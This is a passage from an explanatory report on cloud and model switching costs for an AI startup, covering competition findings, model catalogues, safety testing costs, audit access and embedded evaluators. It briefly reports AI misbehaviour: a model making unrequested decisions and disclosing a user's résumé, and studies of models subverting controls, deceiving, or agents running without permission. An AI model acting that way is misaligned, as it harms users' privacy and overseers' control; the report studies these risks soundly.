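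The CMA found that differences in features and interfaces make it hard for customers to compare, replace or combine services from different clouds, and that providers do too little to explain how to overcome these problems. It is still collecting evidence on the details. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) says it launched a call for evidence in November 2026 on how developers use identity and access management tools, which control what each person or program is allowed to do, and Kubernetes, open-source software for running applications across many machines.

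Some of the rebuilding directly affects safety. If an engineer copies an access rule incorrectly, the assistant might read another shop's orders and reveal a customer's address. The new cloud's content filter may also block different things from the old one, so Fernhill would have to repeat its two hundred test questions before the changeover. Because moving has its own risks, a careful startup might stay with a cloud that has a somewhat weaker filter.

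**Gaps in staff skills** also make the move take longer. The CMA listed the lack of transferable skills among customers' staff as a disincentive to switching. Engineers who know Azure well will work more slowly on AWS at first and probably make more mistakes. At Fernhill, a company of nine, the same engineers may also test the assistant. If so, Fernhill would do less auditing during the ten-week move, and the $60,000 does not include that loss.

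**Committed spend** could matter more once the credits are gone. Suppose Fernhill promises to spend $120,000 over a year in return for a discount, then wants to leave after six months. If the contract requires it to pay the remaining $60,000, its cost of leaving rises from $60,000 to $120,000. The extra cost falls each month and disappears when the year ends, so Fernhill could avoid it by waiting. Waiting might be acceptable if Fernhill wants to leave because the other cloud is cheaper, but less so if it wants to leave because of a safety problem.

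The CMA found that these agreements are widespread and can influence where customers place their computing. But it decided that the agreements do not harm competition in their current form, because other clouds can profitably compete against them.

A startup could also lose sales by leaving. Microsoft lets startups sell through its marketplace to companies that pay from their existing Azure budgets, which can make it easier to win large customers. Fernhill could lose those sales if its place in the marketplace depended on running its product on Azure.

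### What a switching rate below 1 percent proves

According to the CMA's final decision, less than 1 percent of customers switch cloud provider each year. At that rate, at least 95 out of 100 would still be with the same provider after five years. Satisfied customers also stay, so the low rate does not by itself prove lock-in, though it is often taken as evidence of it.

The switching rate alone cannot show how many customers the cost of moving holds back. Suppose ten of 1,000 customers switch in a year, a rate of 1 percent. If 20 would have switched had moving been free, the cost held back ten. If 400 would have switched, it held back 390.

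The interviews and the CMA's other findings suggest that both satisfaction and switching costs help explain why customers stay with their provider. Some of the large customers in Appendix O had never considered switching because they had only recently moved to their provider or were happy with it. One of these had said it was broadly satisfied with prices and service, but later told the CMA that its provider had hardened its stance and was putting more emphasis on commercial terms that increase lock-in.

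The CMA found that many customers think the costs of switching or of using several clouds outweigh the benefits. Microsoft and AWS have also earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years. Those returns may be high because customers cannot easily leave, but a lack of large competitors could also explain them.

We can also infer little about young startups from the figure, because it covers customers of every age and size, and the founders Jigsaw interviewed seem to have moved more freely than most. It excludes customers who keep their main cloud and add a second, which the CMA found is more common than switching but still uncommon among small and medium-sized customers.

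A startup's satisfaction with its cloud is weaker evidence that the cloud's safety tools are good than that its prices are. A startup that has never compared its cloud's content filter with another may be happy with a poor one. If that is why it stays, lower switching costs would not make it move, because it would first have to compare the filters.

### How coding agents could change the calculation

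Most of Fernhill's $60,000 moving cost is engineers' time, and AI coding agents can now do part of that work. Suppose they reduce it from 20 engineer-weeks to eight. The labour then costs $20,000 instead of $50,000, and the whole move costs $30,000 before any charge for the agents. Over 24 months, a safety improvement would need to be worth only $1,250 a month to justify moving, so the $2,000-a-month improvement that Fernhill gave up in the earlier example would now be worth the move.

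The reduction to eight weeks is an assumption, and the actual time saved would depend on what the startup has built. Agents are good at converting database requests and translating configuration files from one cloud's format to another's. They can also explain an unfamiliar cloud to an engineer, which should reduce the skills problem. Agents have improved a lot since the CMA finished its investigation in July 2025, so the CMA's findings on technical barriers may overstate the difficulty for a small startup today.

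Agents cannot release a developer from a committed spend agreement, and they cannot consent on behalf of a client shop whose contract requires approval before another company handles its customers' data. Someone also has to check that the assistant behaves as it did before the move. An agent that misunderstands an access rule may write both the wrong rule and a test that the wrong rule passes. A fair measure of what agents save would therefore cover the whole move, including checks before the changeover and any repairs afterwards.

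Cheaper coding could also make some startups more dependent on their cloud provider. If an agent can connect a product to ten Azure services in a few days, a founder has less reason to stop at five, particularly when the other five bring another $125,000 in credits. Whether this matters depends on whether agents can remove the connections as cheaply as they make them.

The credits might also shrink. In the simplest model of switching costs, the opening discount equals the cost of leaving. If agents halved that cost across the market, cloud companies would have less reason to give large credits, and startups like Fernhill would pay more in their first year in exchange for an easier exit.

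## Choosing a model from within one cloud, and replacing it later

Fernhill could avoid most of the $60,000 cost of switching clouds if it found a safer model in its current cloud's catalogue. Its freedom to do this depends on which models the cloud sells and how much of the assistant it would have to rebuild around a new one.

### Which models each cloud sells

Microsoft advertises more than 11,000 models in Foundry, far more than Google or Amazon offers. A startup like Fernhill needs only one or two models that can handle an annoyed shopper, so the total matters less than whether a cloud offers the three leading families of closed models, whose makers do not release the weights: OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

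| Model family | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT models | Yes | Yes | Invitation-only preview |
| Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini | No | No | Yes |

Google does not offer Gemini on rival clouds, as Techzine's *Microsoft Foundry Agent Service offers a choice of more AI models* noted. Bedrock does offer Gemma, Google's family of smaller open-weight models, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) listed among its additions that December.

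OpenAI's leading models reached Google Cloud only in October 2026, as a limited preview. Approved customers may use the preview for development and internal tests, but not in production, according to *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (EconoTimes, 2026). Morange, in *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*, called Google the only hyperscaler with all three leading closed model families, but that is so far true only for testing. Fernhill could put its two hundred questions to GPT-6 Astra on Google Cloud, but could not let shoppers talk to the model. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* that Google had yet to add an option to store none of the customer's data.

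A startup with a live product can use two of the three leading model families on any hyperscaler. It needs a separate account with another company to use the third, and its cloud credits may not cover that bill.

It is harder for one cloud to keep open-weight models from another, because any company can download and serve them if the licence allows it. In February 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced support for models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Qwen and the maker of GLM. Amazon has since released its own open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and can run on customers' own machines (Haranas, *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026).

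### How the exclusive deals came apart

Customers had less choice when the CMA wrote its provisional report, published in early 2025. Microsoft was the only hyperscaler selling OpenAI's models, and each of the three hyperscalers mostly kept its own closed models on its own platform. An AWS customer who wanted a GPT model had to get it from Microsoft or OpenAI.

Some customers chose their cloud to get a particular model. One cloud company told the CMA that businesses were choosing Azure to get OpenAI's models, and pointed to press reports that TikTok and Intuit, which had previously used other clouds, were each spending millions of dollars a month on those models. Microsoft said that more than a third of its 53,000 Azure AI customers had been new to Azure within the previous year. These cases reverse the chain from credits to safety, because the choice of model led to the choice of cloud.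 A startup may be on Azure because it wanted GPT, in which case its use of GPT is no evidence that Azure narrowed its choice.

AI mattered less to the large companies the CMA surveyed, which rated the importance of a provider's AI capabilities in choosing their main cloud at about 2.5 out of 5. Two of them considered AI extremely important but had chosen their cloud before it became important to them. A startup founded in 2026 to sell an AI product has no such earlier choice, so the availability of a model probably counts for more when it first chooses a cloud.

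FTC staff examined the contracts behind Microsoft's exclusive position, among others. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that the clouds had obtained rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, to degrees that varied by partnership. The contracts also required the AI developer to spend a large part of the cloud's investment on that cloud's services. Staff warned that such terms, together with technical barriers, could make it harder for the developer to switch clouds or use several at once.

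The developers in that study were OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy enormous amounts of computing and negotiate their own contracts. The study did not examine small startups, and its confidential evidence ends in September 2024. Its findings on required spending don't automatically apply to Fernhill, which has made no multibillion-dollar commitment. Exclusivity does affect Fernhill indirectly, because a clause between two much larger companies can remove a model from its catalogue.

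Most of the exclusivity has since ended. Microsoft (2025) announced in November 2025 that it would sell Claude, and it says Claude is now generally available in Foundry. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* reported that Amazon and OpenAI agreed a partnership worth up to $50 billion in February 2026, which initially raised legal concerns at Microsoft. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right in April. OpenAI's models appeared in preview on Bedrock the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). By September, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) had announced that OpenAI's most capable model was available without preview restrictions.

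AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that customers had been asking for OpenAI's models "for a really long time", The Next Web reported. Apparently they had preferred, at least for some of their work, to wait for their own cloud to add the models rather than buy them from Microsoft. That is modest evidence for the middle link of the chain. OpenAI (2026) reported in December that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's, in less than six months. This suggests that customers readily try a new model once it appears in an account they already have, although growth from zero is always fast.

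Fernhill has no say in these deals. They widened its choice of models in 2026, but future negotiations could narrow it again. Google could start selling Gemini through AWS at any time, or continue to refuse.

### Whether the choice affects safety

A wide catalogue is useful for safety only if its models behave differently. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that models with similar benchmark scores are imperfect substitutes, partly because they vary in how much initiative they take, how cautious they are, how readily they make assumptions and how well they conform to human intentions.

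Taboga's examples come from Moonshot AI's Kimi models. Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, can be too proactive when a prompt is ambiguous and make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. In Fernhill's product, it could grant a refund to a shopper who had only asked about the policy. An earlier Kimi model disclosed one user's résumé to an unrelated person, and Fernhill fears a similar accident with its customers' addresses.

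These incidents are weak grounds for choosing between models because they involve only one maker and don't show how often its models fail. A rival model whose faults nobody has published could be worse. A fair comparison requires giving each model the same questions and instructions, then counting the failures.

Telling two models apart takes more test questions than a founder might expect. If one model makes a false promise in 3 percent of awkward conversations and another in 1.5 percent, Fernhill should expect about six failures from the first and three from the second in two hundred conversations with each. Chance could easily produce that gap. Fernhill would need about 1,500 conversations with each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a model answers two hundred questions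 about recalled heaters without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent.

Fernhill's tests can therefore rule out a bad model but will often fail to distinguish between two decent ones. To detect smaller differences, Fernhill depends on larger evaluations run by others, which help only if they test tasks similar to those in its own product. For example, a model's record of refusing to discuss chemical weapons is little help in predicting whether it will invent a returns policy.

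Fernhill is still responsible. Microsoft tells customers that they must select an appropriate model, read its maker's documentation and add suitable safeguards. If two makers report results on different tests, Fernhill cannot compare their models without doing some testing itself.

Little evidence suggests that most buyers choose models based on such results. According to Pogorelec, Michael Gerstenhaber, a vice president at Google Cloud, said that customers can select and switch models based on performance, response times and cost. He was describing his product, not reporting a survey, but it is telling that someone selling the product didn't mention safety as a reason to switch.

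Taboga writes that banks, healthcare providers, lawyers and public bodies need documented data handling, the ability to audit, and a supplier they can hold liable. Users cite such concerns among their reasons for not adopting open-weight models. But these requirements apply to the supplier, and a supplier with an excellent contract may still sell a model that makes up refund policies. If Fernhill's client shops demand only the contract, Fernhill has a commercial reason to compare contracts but not to run 1,500 conversations.

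### What it costs to replace a model

In the earlier example, switching models cost $6,000, or twelve days' work for an engineer at $500 a day. Fernhill might divide those days as follows. The figures are invented and exclude platform charges for running the tests or the training.

| Task | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting the model to Fernhill's program and tools | 1 | $500 |
| Rewriting the standing instructions | 3 | $1,500 |
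| Repeating the fine-tuning | 2 | $1,000 |
| Repeating the safety tests | 6 | $3,000 |
| **Total** | **12** | **$6,000** |

Model platforms have made **reconnecting** the easiest part. AWS's *Models at a glance* says customers can swap models in and out "without rewriting code". That is roughly right if Fernhill's program uses a request format that both models accept. AWS's *Endpoint availability by models* lists two addresses where a program can send requests. Both accept OpenAI's Chat Completions format and Anthropic's Messages format, but only one accepts OpenAI's Responses format. A program written for Responses would need some changes if the replacement model were available only at the other address.

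The tools need a little more care. When a shopper asks about her blender, the model has to look up her order in Fernhill's database, and a new model might use the wrong order number or skip the lookup. Credentials and access rules may also need setting up again. Taboga counts these among switching costs, along with collections of prompts and links to other companies' applications.

Rewriting the instructions takes longer because many of them were written to correct the old model's mistakes. For example, if the old model sometimes failed to ask for an order number, an engineer may have written the rule three times and added a stern warning. A new model that follows instructions more literally might then refuse to discuss refunds with any customer who can't provide the number. The program would run without an error, so someone would notice the problem only by reading the answers.

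Two models can accept the same request and return equally well-formed replies, even if one of those replies gives away £200. A promise that developers can switch models without changing their code therefore offers limited reassurance.

Fernhill has to repeat its **fine-tuning** when it changes models, because the adjustments that training made to the old model are useless in a different one. It owns the few hundred example conversations and can reuse them for any model, but it has to check the result of the new training. If the platform does not offer fine-tuning for the new model, Fernhill must try to get the same behaviour from instructions alone.

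**Safety tests** account for half the work. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so suppose Fernhill asks each of its 200 questions three times. An employee who spends three minutes on each of the 600 answers needs 30 hours, or nearly four days. The other two days go to new questions that target weaknesses found in the new model. An AI grader could read the answers in minutes, but someone would have to check a sample of its grades, especially if the grader were the same model being tested.

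### How careful testing can tie a startup to a model

Safety testing makes switching more expensive for Fernhill than for a careless competitor, which would skip the tests and switch for $3,000. Over 24 months, the competitor would switch for any improvement worth more than $125 a month, while Fernhill would need $250.

The problem gets worse as testing becomes more specific to one model. After a year with its model, Fernhill knows that it becomes too generous when shoppers mention a bereavement, and that it confuses two similar heaters. Fernhill has written forty test questions about these faults and set its guardrail to catch both. This work has made the product safer, but much of it is useless for a model with different faults. Taboga lists evaluation suites tuned to a particular model's behaviour among the costs of switching. These suites are one source of the learning-based lock-in that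 Xu and colleagues describe.

Testing can also help a developer switch to a safer model. The careless competitor could switch easily, but without tests it has no way to find out which model is safer, so it would mostly switch to whichever has the lowest price.

The balance between these effects depends on how much of the testing carries over to a new model. A test of whether the assistant ever promises a refund without an order number concerns the product and suits any model, but a test written for one model's weakness for bereaved shoppers may not. If Fernhill keeps the two kinds separate, it can run the general tests on each promising new model in a day or so and spend the remaining days only on a model that does well.

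Model makers have a stake in how easily customers can apply this knowledge to another model. Xu and colleagues study this with a formal model in which an established maker sets its fee and decides how open to be, meaning what documentation, tools and rights it gives to companies that adapt its model. A customer then builds a product, and learns from doing so, before a rival maker arrives. Openness makes the first maker's model easier to adapt, but some of the published material also helps the customer adapt the rival's.

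The maker's best strategy changes with the strength of the learning:

- When customers learn little that is specific to the model, the maker charges a high fee, opens everything, and lets them leave when the rival arrives.
- With stronger learning, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness, so that the rival's model is more expensive to adapt.
- With stronger learning still, it lowers its fee to encourage early use. Customers then build up enough experience to stay, and the maker can afford to be somewhat more open again.

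The middle case is the worrying one for safety. A maker might withhold documentation or adaptation tools that would help its customers test their products, because the same material would help them leave. The last case resembles the opening discounts of ordinary switching-cost theory, except that a cheap model attracts customers and what their own staff have learned keeps them from leaving. Xu and colleagues find that a maker has more trouble keeping customers who can reuse their experience with another model. Their results are theoretical and do not measure how much of a real company's experience is reusable.

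Startups can also avoid depending on a single model by using several from the start. Xu and colleagues mention that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, combines models from several developers. Pogorelec's example, which is very close to Fernhill, is a customer-service assistant that uses a cheap model to sort messages and a more capable one to investigate complaints. With this setup, Fernhill would have two models to test, but it would already be connected to both and have some experience with them if it wanted to move one model's work to the other.

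### When the maker retires a model

Fernhill can delay the cost of replacing its model but cannot avoid it. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model became available on Bedrock on 8 September 2026 and could be retired as early as 8 September 2027, after a legacy period of at least six months. A startup that adopted it on the first day can count on a year of use, but one that adopts it in March 2027 can count on only about six months.

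A voluntary switch is harder to justify when the new model may not last long. If the model might last only twelve months, Fernhill has to recover the $6,000 cost of switching in that time, so the improvement must be worth $500 a month, instead of $250 a month over two years. A startup may therefore pass up a safer model that it would have adopted if it expected the model to last longer.

The case for moving to a competitor is stronger once the maker retires Fernhill's current model, because Fernhill must then change models even if it stays. Suppose the maker offers a successor from the same family. Fernhill's instructions and fine-tuning need only a day each, because its engineers know how the family behaves, and they don't have to reconnect the program. But the successor is still a new model, so Fernhill should repeat all six days of safety tests. Staying with the maker therefore costs $4,000,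 compared with $6,000 for going to a competitor.

Moving to the competitor now costs only $2,000 more than staying. To recover that over twelve months, Fernhill would need to save $167 a month, a third of the saving it would have needed to justify a voluntary move. The safety tests no longer affect the comparison because Fernhill must pay for them either way. Careful testing therefore makes leaving more expensive while the current model is still available, but hardly adds to the extra cost of leaving when that model is retired.

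It is uncertain whether startups use these occasions well. Six months is plenty of time for twelve days' work, but a company of nine may leave the job until the last two weeks and accept whatever successor the maker recommends. A forced move also carries a risk, because Fernhill loses the model it spent a year learning to control, and the replacement may score better on general benchmarks but worse on Fernhill's heaters. Makers may also change a model without retiring it, which makes the old test results less reliable than Fernhill supposes.

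### How readily customers switch in practice

Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, make switching look easy. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62 percent of its traffic in one week of January 2026, measured in tokens (fragments of text about the length of a short word). By a week in late July, their share had fallen to 23 percent.

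Traffic to these models rose over the same six months from 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 13.2 trillion, so the fall in their share does not mean that customers abandoned them. Their share fell because all other traffic on OpenRouter grew faster, from about 2.9 trillion tokens a week to 44.8 trillion. Much of that growth could be new work that never ran on a closed model, such as an agent reading thousands of files overnight, so we cannot tell from these figures how many companies replaced one model with another.

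Earlier data from the same marketplace suggested the opposite. Taboga cites a study of traffic between May and September 2025 in which closed models handled about 80 percent of tokens. Their average price was $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which achieved about 90 percent of their performance. Customers were evidently paying for something besides benchmark scores, and Taboga takes this to include reliability, integration and avoiding migration costs. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because one covers all closed models and the other only those from four laboratories.

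At least one startup, Lindy, reportedly shifted all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek's open-weight models to save several million dollars. Savings that large far exceed the cost of a few weeks of engineers' time.

A smaller company might decide differently at the same prices. Suppose Fernhill sends a million prompts a month, averaging 2,500 tokens. At average 2025 prices, it would pay $4,650 a month for a closed model and $575 for an open one, so a $6,000 switch would pay for itself in about six weeks. A company sending 50,000 prompts a month would save only about $204 a month, or $4,890 over two years, which is less than the cost of switching. Heavy users have the strongest reason to move and generate most of the tokens, so a small proportion of customers can cause a large change in traffic.

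OpenRouter's figures also exclude many of the startups most likely to be tied to a cloud. They don't cover companies that call models directly through Bedrock, Foundry or Google Cloud, as companies spending cloud credits on models normally would, or those that use Anthropic's or OpenAI's own API. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed to make models easy to exchange. Their behavior shows what people do when connecting to another model takes almost no work, but they are a poor sample of companies that find it harder.

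Chinese models on Bedrock give cloud customers some of that ease. Fernhill could move from Claude to DeepSeek without opening an account with a Chinese company. That should remove much of the concern Taboga describes about Chinese laws that compel companies to cooperate with state intelligence, provided AWS runs the model and keeps the prompts. Hosting on AWS would not change how the model behaves, so Fernhill would still have to find out whether it invents refund policies or reveals addresses.

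At a million prompts a month, the open model would save Fernhill $4,075. If it made more mistakes, costing Fernhill $3,000 a month in refunds and lost clients, Fernhill would still gain by switching, even if shoppers lost much more, so low switching costs would have made the assistant less safe.

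## What a startup can audit in a model it does not own

Fernhill can put a price on a model's mistakes only if it can find them, and how it looks for them depends on what the upstream providers let it see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs to a system and read the outputs, from white-box access, which also lets the auditor examine the system's internal workings. Outside-the-box access covers records of how the developer built and tested the system. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which audits AI models and stands to gain from wider access.

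### What each level of access can show

The easiest evidence to get is whatever the model's maker has published. Fernhill might learn from it whether the maker tested for leaks of personal data, but not how the model handles an unfamiliar returns policy. The documents can also be vague about training. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI companies on disclosure, gave OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquired the data for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI had described the data as including public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Fernhill could not tell from that description whether the models were trained on real customer-service conversations.

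Reviewers who see more than the public sometimes reach different conclusions. Anthropic showed a private version of its August 2026 risk report to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had also reviewed the February report and expected Anthropic to update the public version, so a customer who read it only once could have outdated information.

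Fernhill can learn how the model behaves in its own product by asking it questions. If the assistant promises a refund without an order number, Fernhill has found a fault and doesn't need to see inside the model to confirm it. Showing that a fault is absent is much harder. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can try every possible input, so auditors must guess which ones matter. A strange string of characters that makes the assistant reveal an address could go unnoticed for years.

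Black-box tests also cannot show which part of a system produced a result. If the assistant withholds an address, either the model refused or the platform's filter blocked the answer, and the difference matters if Fernhill later moves to a cloud with a weaker filter. Asking the model why it promised a refund helps little, because a model's explanation often does not match how it reached its answer.

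*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access. It treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit, and argues that the results accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice and that the method works on any model. It does not settle when an auditor needs more access. The harms Fernhill worries about would all appear in the assistant's answers, so asking the assistant questions is the right way for Fernhill to start.

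The claim about practice holds only if the provider treats test questions like any others. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. Fernhill can reduce this risk by keeping its questions private and wording them like ordinary shoppers' messages.

Some APIs return extra outputs, such as the probabilities the model assigned to candidates for each token it wrote. Suppose Fernhill asks the model whether a shopper can have a refund without an order number, requiring a one-word answer, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 3 percent. Fernhill learns this from a single request. Without the probabilities, it would have to repeat the request about a hundred times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing "Yes" at least once. The method is less useful for ordinary replies, where a false promise can take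 many forms. Auditors can also use the probabilities to search for harmful inputs, because they show whether a change of wording brings the model closer to failing, though not why it fails.

An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. She can also study the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' political views. Black-box testers can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but may not ask the questions that reveal a difference. If nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes the two groups, the auditor has stronger evidence that it will not pander to either. She can also fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples to see whether an ability its maker tried to remove comes back easily.

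Fernhill could run all these tests on an open-weight model if it hired someone with the skills. Some of the benefit extends to closed models. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

Even with complete access to the weights, Fernhill would not learn how the maker trained the model. Training data and internal test results could show whether the maker had trained on a benchmark's questions, or which faults its staff already knew about. A company can release a model's weights without releasing any of these records.

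### Testing whether the model is the one advertised

Whatever Fernhill learns about a model applies only to the version it tested. The company serving the model might quantise it (store the weights less precisely) to save money, add a watermark to its answers, or make a mistake in the settings. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test that a customer can use to detect such differences.

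The customer collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service under test. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

difference = similarity within the trusted sample + similarity within the service's sample − 2 × similarity between the samples

where each similarity is an average over pairs. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 20, the difference is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0, as we would expect from identical models. If they match at only 17, the difference is 6.

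Chance alone can produce a small difference. To allow for this, the customer can pool all the answers, split them into two groups at random and recalculate the difference, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give a difference as large as the real one, the customer concludes that the service is running a different model.

Gao and colleagues collected 250 answers from each source, using 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each. At that sample size, the test detected quantisation and watermarking in a median of 77.4 percent of trials, so it would often miss a real change. It was weaker against mild quantisation, and weaker again when the testers compared characters instead of tokens, as customers often must because many APIs return only text. The test almost always detected when the service used an entirely different model, except between closely related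 models in Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three times in four.

The researchers then tested 31 Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per test. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures, while every service they tested on Azure passed. So did every service from Together AI, which Liang co-founded. The researchers did not share their results with Together AI before publication.

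A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why they differ or whether they are less safe. Some services differed from the original Llama model about as much as a completely different model would, but larger differences were only moderately associated with larger differences in accuracy on coding problems. The results are more than two years old and concern models that Fernhill probably wouldn't choose today, so they justify testing Bedrock but don't show that it alters its current models.

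Unofficial resellers are a greater concern. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three of them and found that services one sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models on mathematics and science questions. It cautions that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled questions. A startup with credits for an official platform has little reason to use a reseller, but once the credits run out, it may be tempted by one that advertises the same model at half the price.

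Fernhill has no trusted copy of a closed model like Claude. It could open a second account, on Anthropic's own API, and compare Claude there with Claude on Bedrock without moving its product. If the two differ, Fernhill cannot tell which one is the original.

A startup can more easily test whether the model changes over time. Fernhill saves 250 answers on the day it launches, then asks the same questions every week and compares the new answers with the saved ones. At 2,500 tokens per question and the average 2025 price for closed models, each round costs about $1.16, or $60 a year. Fernhill must use the same instructions and settings each time, because changing them could also change the answers.

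Weekly testing also produces false alarms. At the 5 percent threshold, Fernhill should expect two or three a year even if the model never changes. A 1 percent threshold reduces this to about one every two years but misses more real changes. Fernhill could keep the 5 percent threshold and repeat the test after each alarm, then rerun its safety questions only if the second test also raises an alarm. The weekly test would probably miss a change that affects only advice about one recalled heater, so Fernhill still needs to run the heater questions separately and regularly.

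### What a customer may test, publish and record

Unlike ordinary test questions, test attacks don't look like normal use. If Fernhill hires someone to spend a week trying to extract addresses, the tester will send the kind of messages that upstream providers' abuse checks are designed to detect. Provider staff may read those messages, and Fernhill could conceivably lose access to the model. It should get written permission before any test that tries to defeat the provider's own safeguards, and use invented shoppers and addresses in all its tests.

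A startup should put its questions to the company that reviews suspicious exchanges for its combination of cloud and model. For Claude in Foundry, that company is Anthropic, not Microsoft. A startup that runs an open-weight model on its own virtual machines avoids this problem because it does not send prompts to a shared model service.

Publishing the results of an audit requires separate permission. Burnat and Davidson (2026) observe in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* that contract restrictions often prevent outsiders from reproducing a vendor's safety claims, and that auditors may have to negotiate which data they see and what they can publish. Fernhill doesn't need to publish anything to fix its own assistant. But if no customer publishes, every startup using the same model has to pay to discover the same faults.

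Logs are less of a problem, since Fernhill's program can record each prompt and answer with the date and the model's name. It should also record any message its guardrail blocked. Any copies that AWS, Microsoft, Google or Anthropic keep are for those companies' own abuse checks, and Fernhill cannot assume it will have access to them after an incident. Fernhill also cannot log anything the provider does not return, such as reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

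Notice of changes is less consistent. AWS publishes the dates when models will be retired, but these don't cover changes made before then. When Gao and colleagues ran their tests, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes to how they served the models that could affect the answers. Fireworks AI mentioned that it reused stored answers to similar questions, and Together AI mentioned quantisation. The terms can also change quickly, as the data-sharing terms for Claude Fable 5 did between June and October 2026.

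### What the embedded evaluators can see

Casper and colleagues suggested that developers could give auditors more access without risking leaks by having them work in secure rooms on site, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. AI companies began doing something similar in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

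*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the METR team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. However, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) noted that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower and varies by organisation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce says its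 access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Auditor | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Fernhill | Answers from released models, with any extra outputs the API returns | Its own results, if its contract allows |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and unpublished information | Its findings, subject to redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redactions of confidential information |
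| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and past transcripts | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the programme falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. He quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

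Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, is quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI employees and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

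Even so, Fernhill's position is far weaker than an embedded evaluator's. If the assistant reveals an address, Fernhill can reproduce the conversation and perhaps find a wording that prevents the leak. An embedded evaluator with access to training records might discover that an earlier version of the model did the same thing, or that the maker's test for such leaks never worked.

### Whether a startup can rely on their reports

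These evaluators mostly study dangers that Fernhill could never test for itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could have started running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. A customer-service startup has good reason to want that checked, but it cannot learn from the result whether its assistant will invent a refund policy.

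Some of the work is more relevant to Fernhill. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests for deception miss obvious cases, Fernhill should put less trust in OpenAI's published results and ask more of its own questions about false promises. Because Transluce can publish results only on released models, its report will at least cover models that customers can use.

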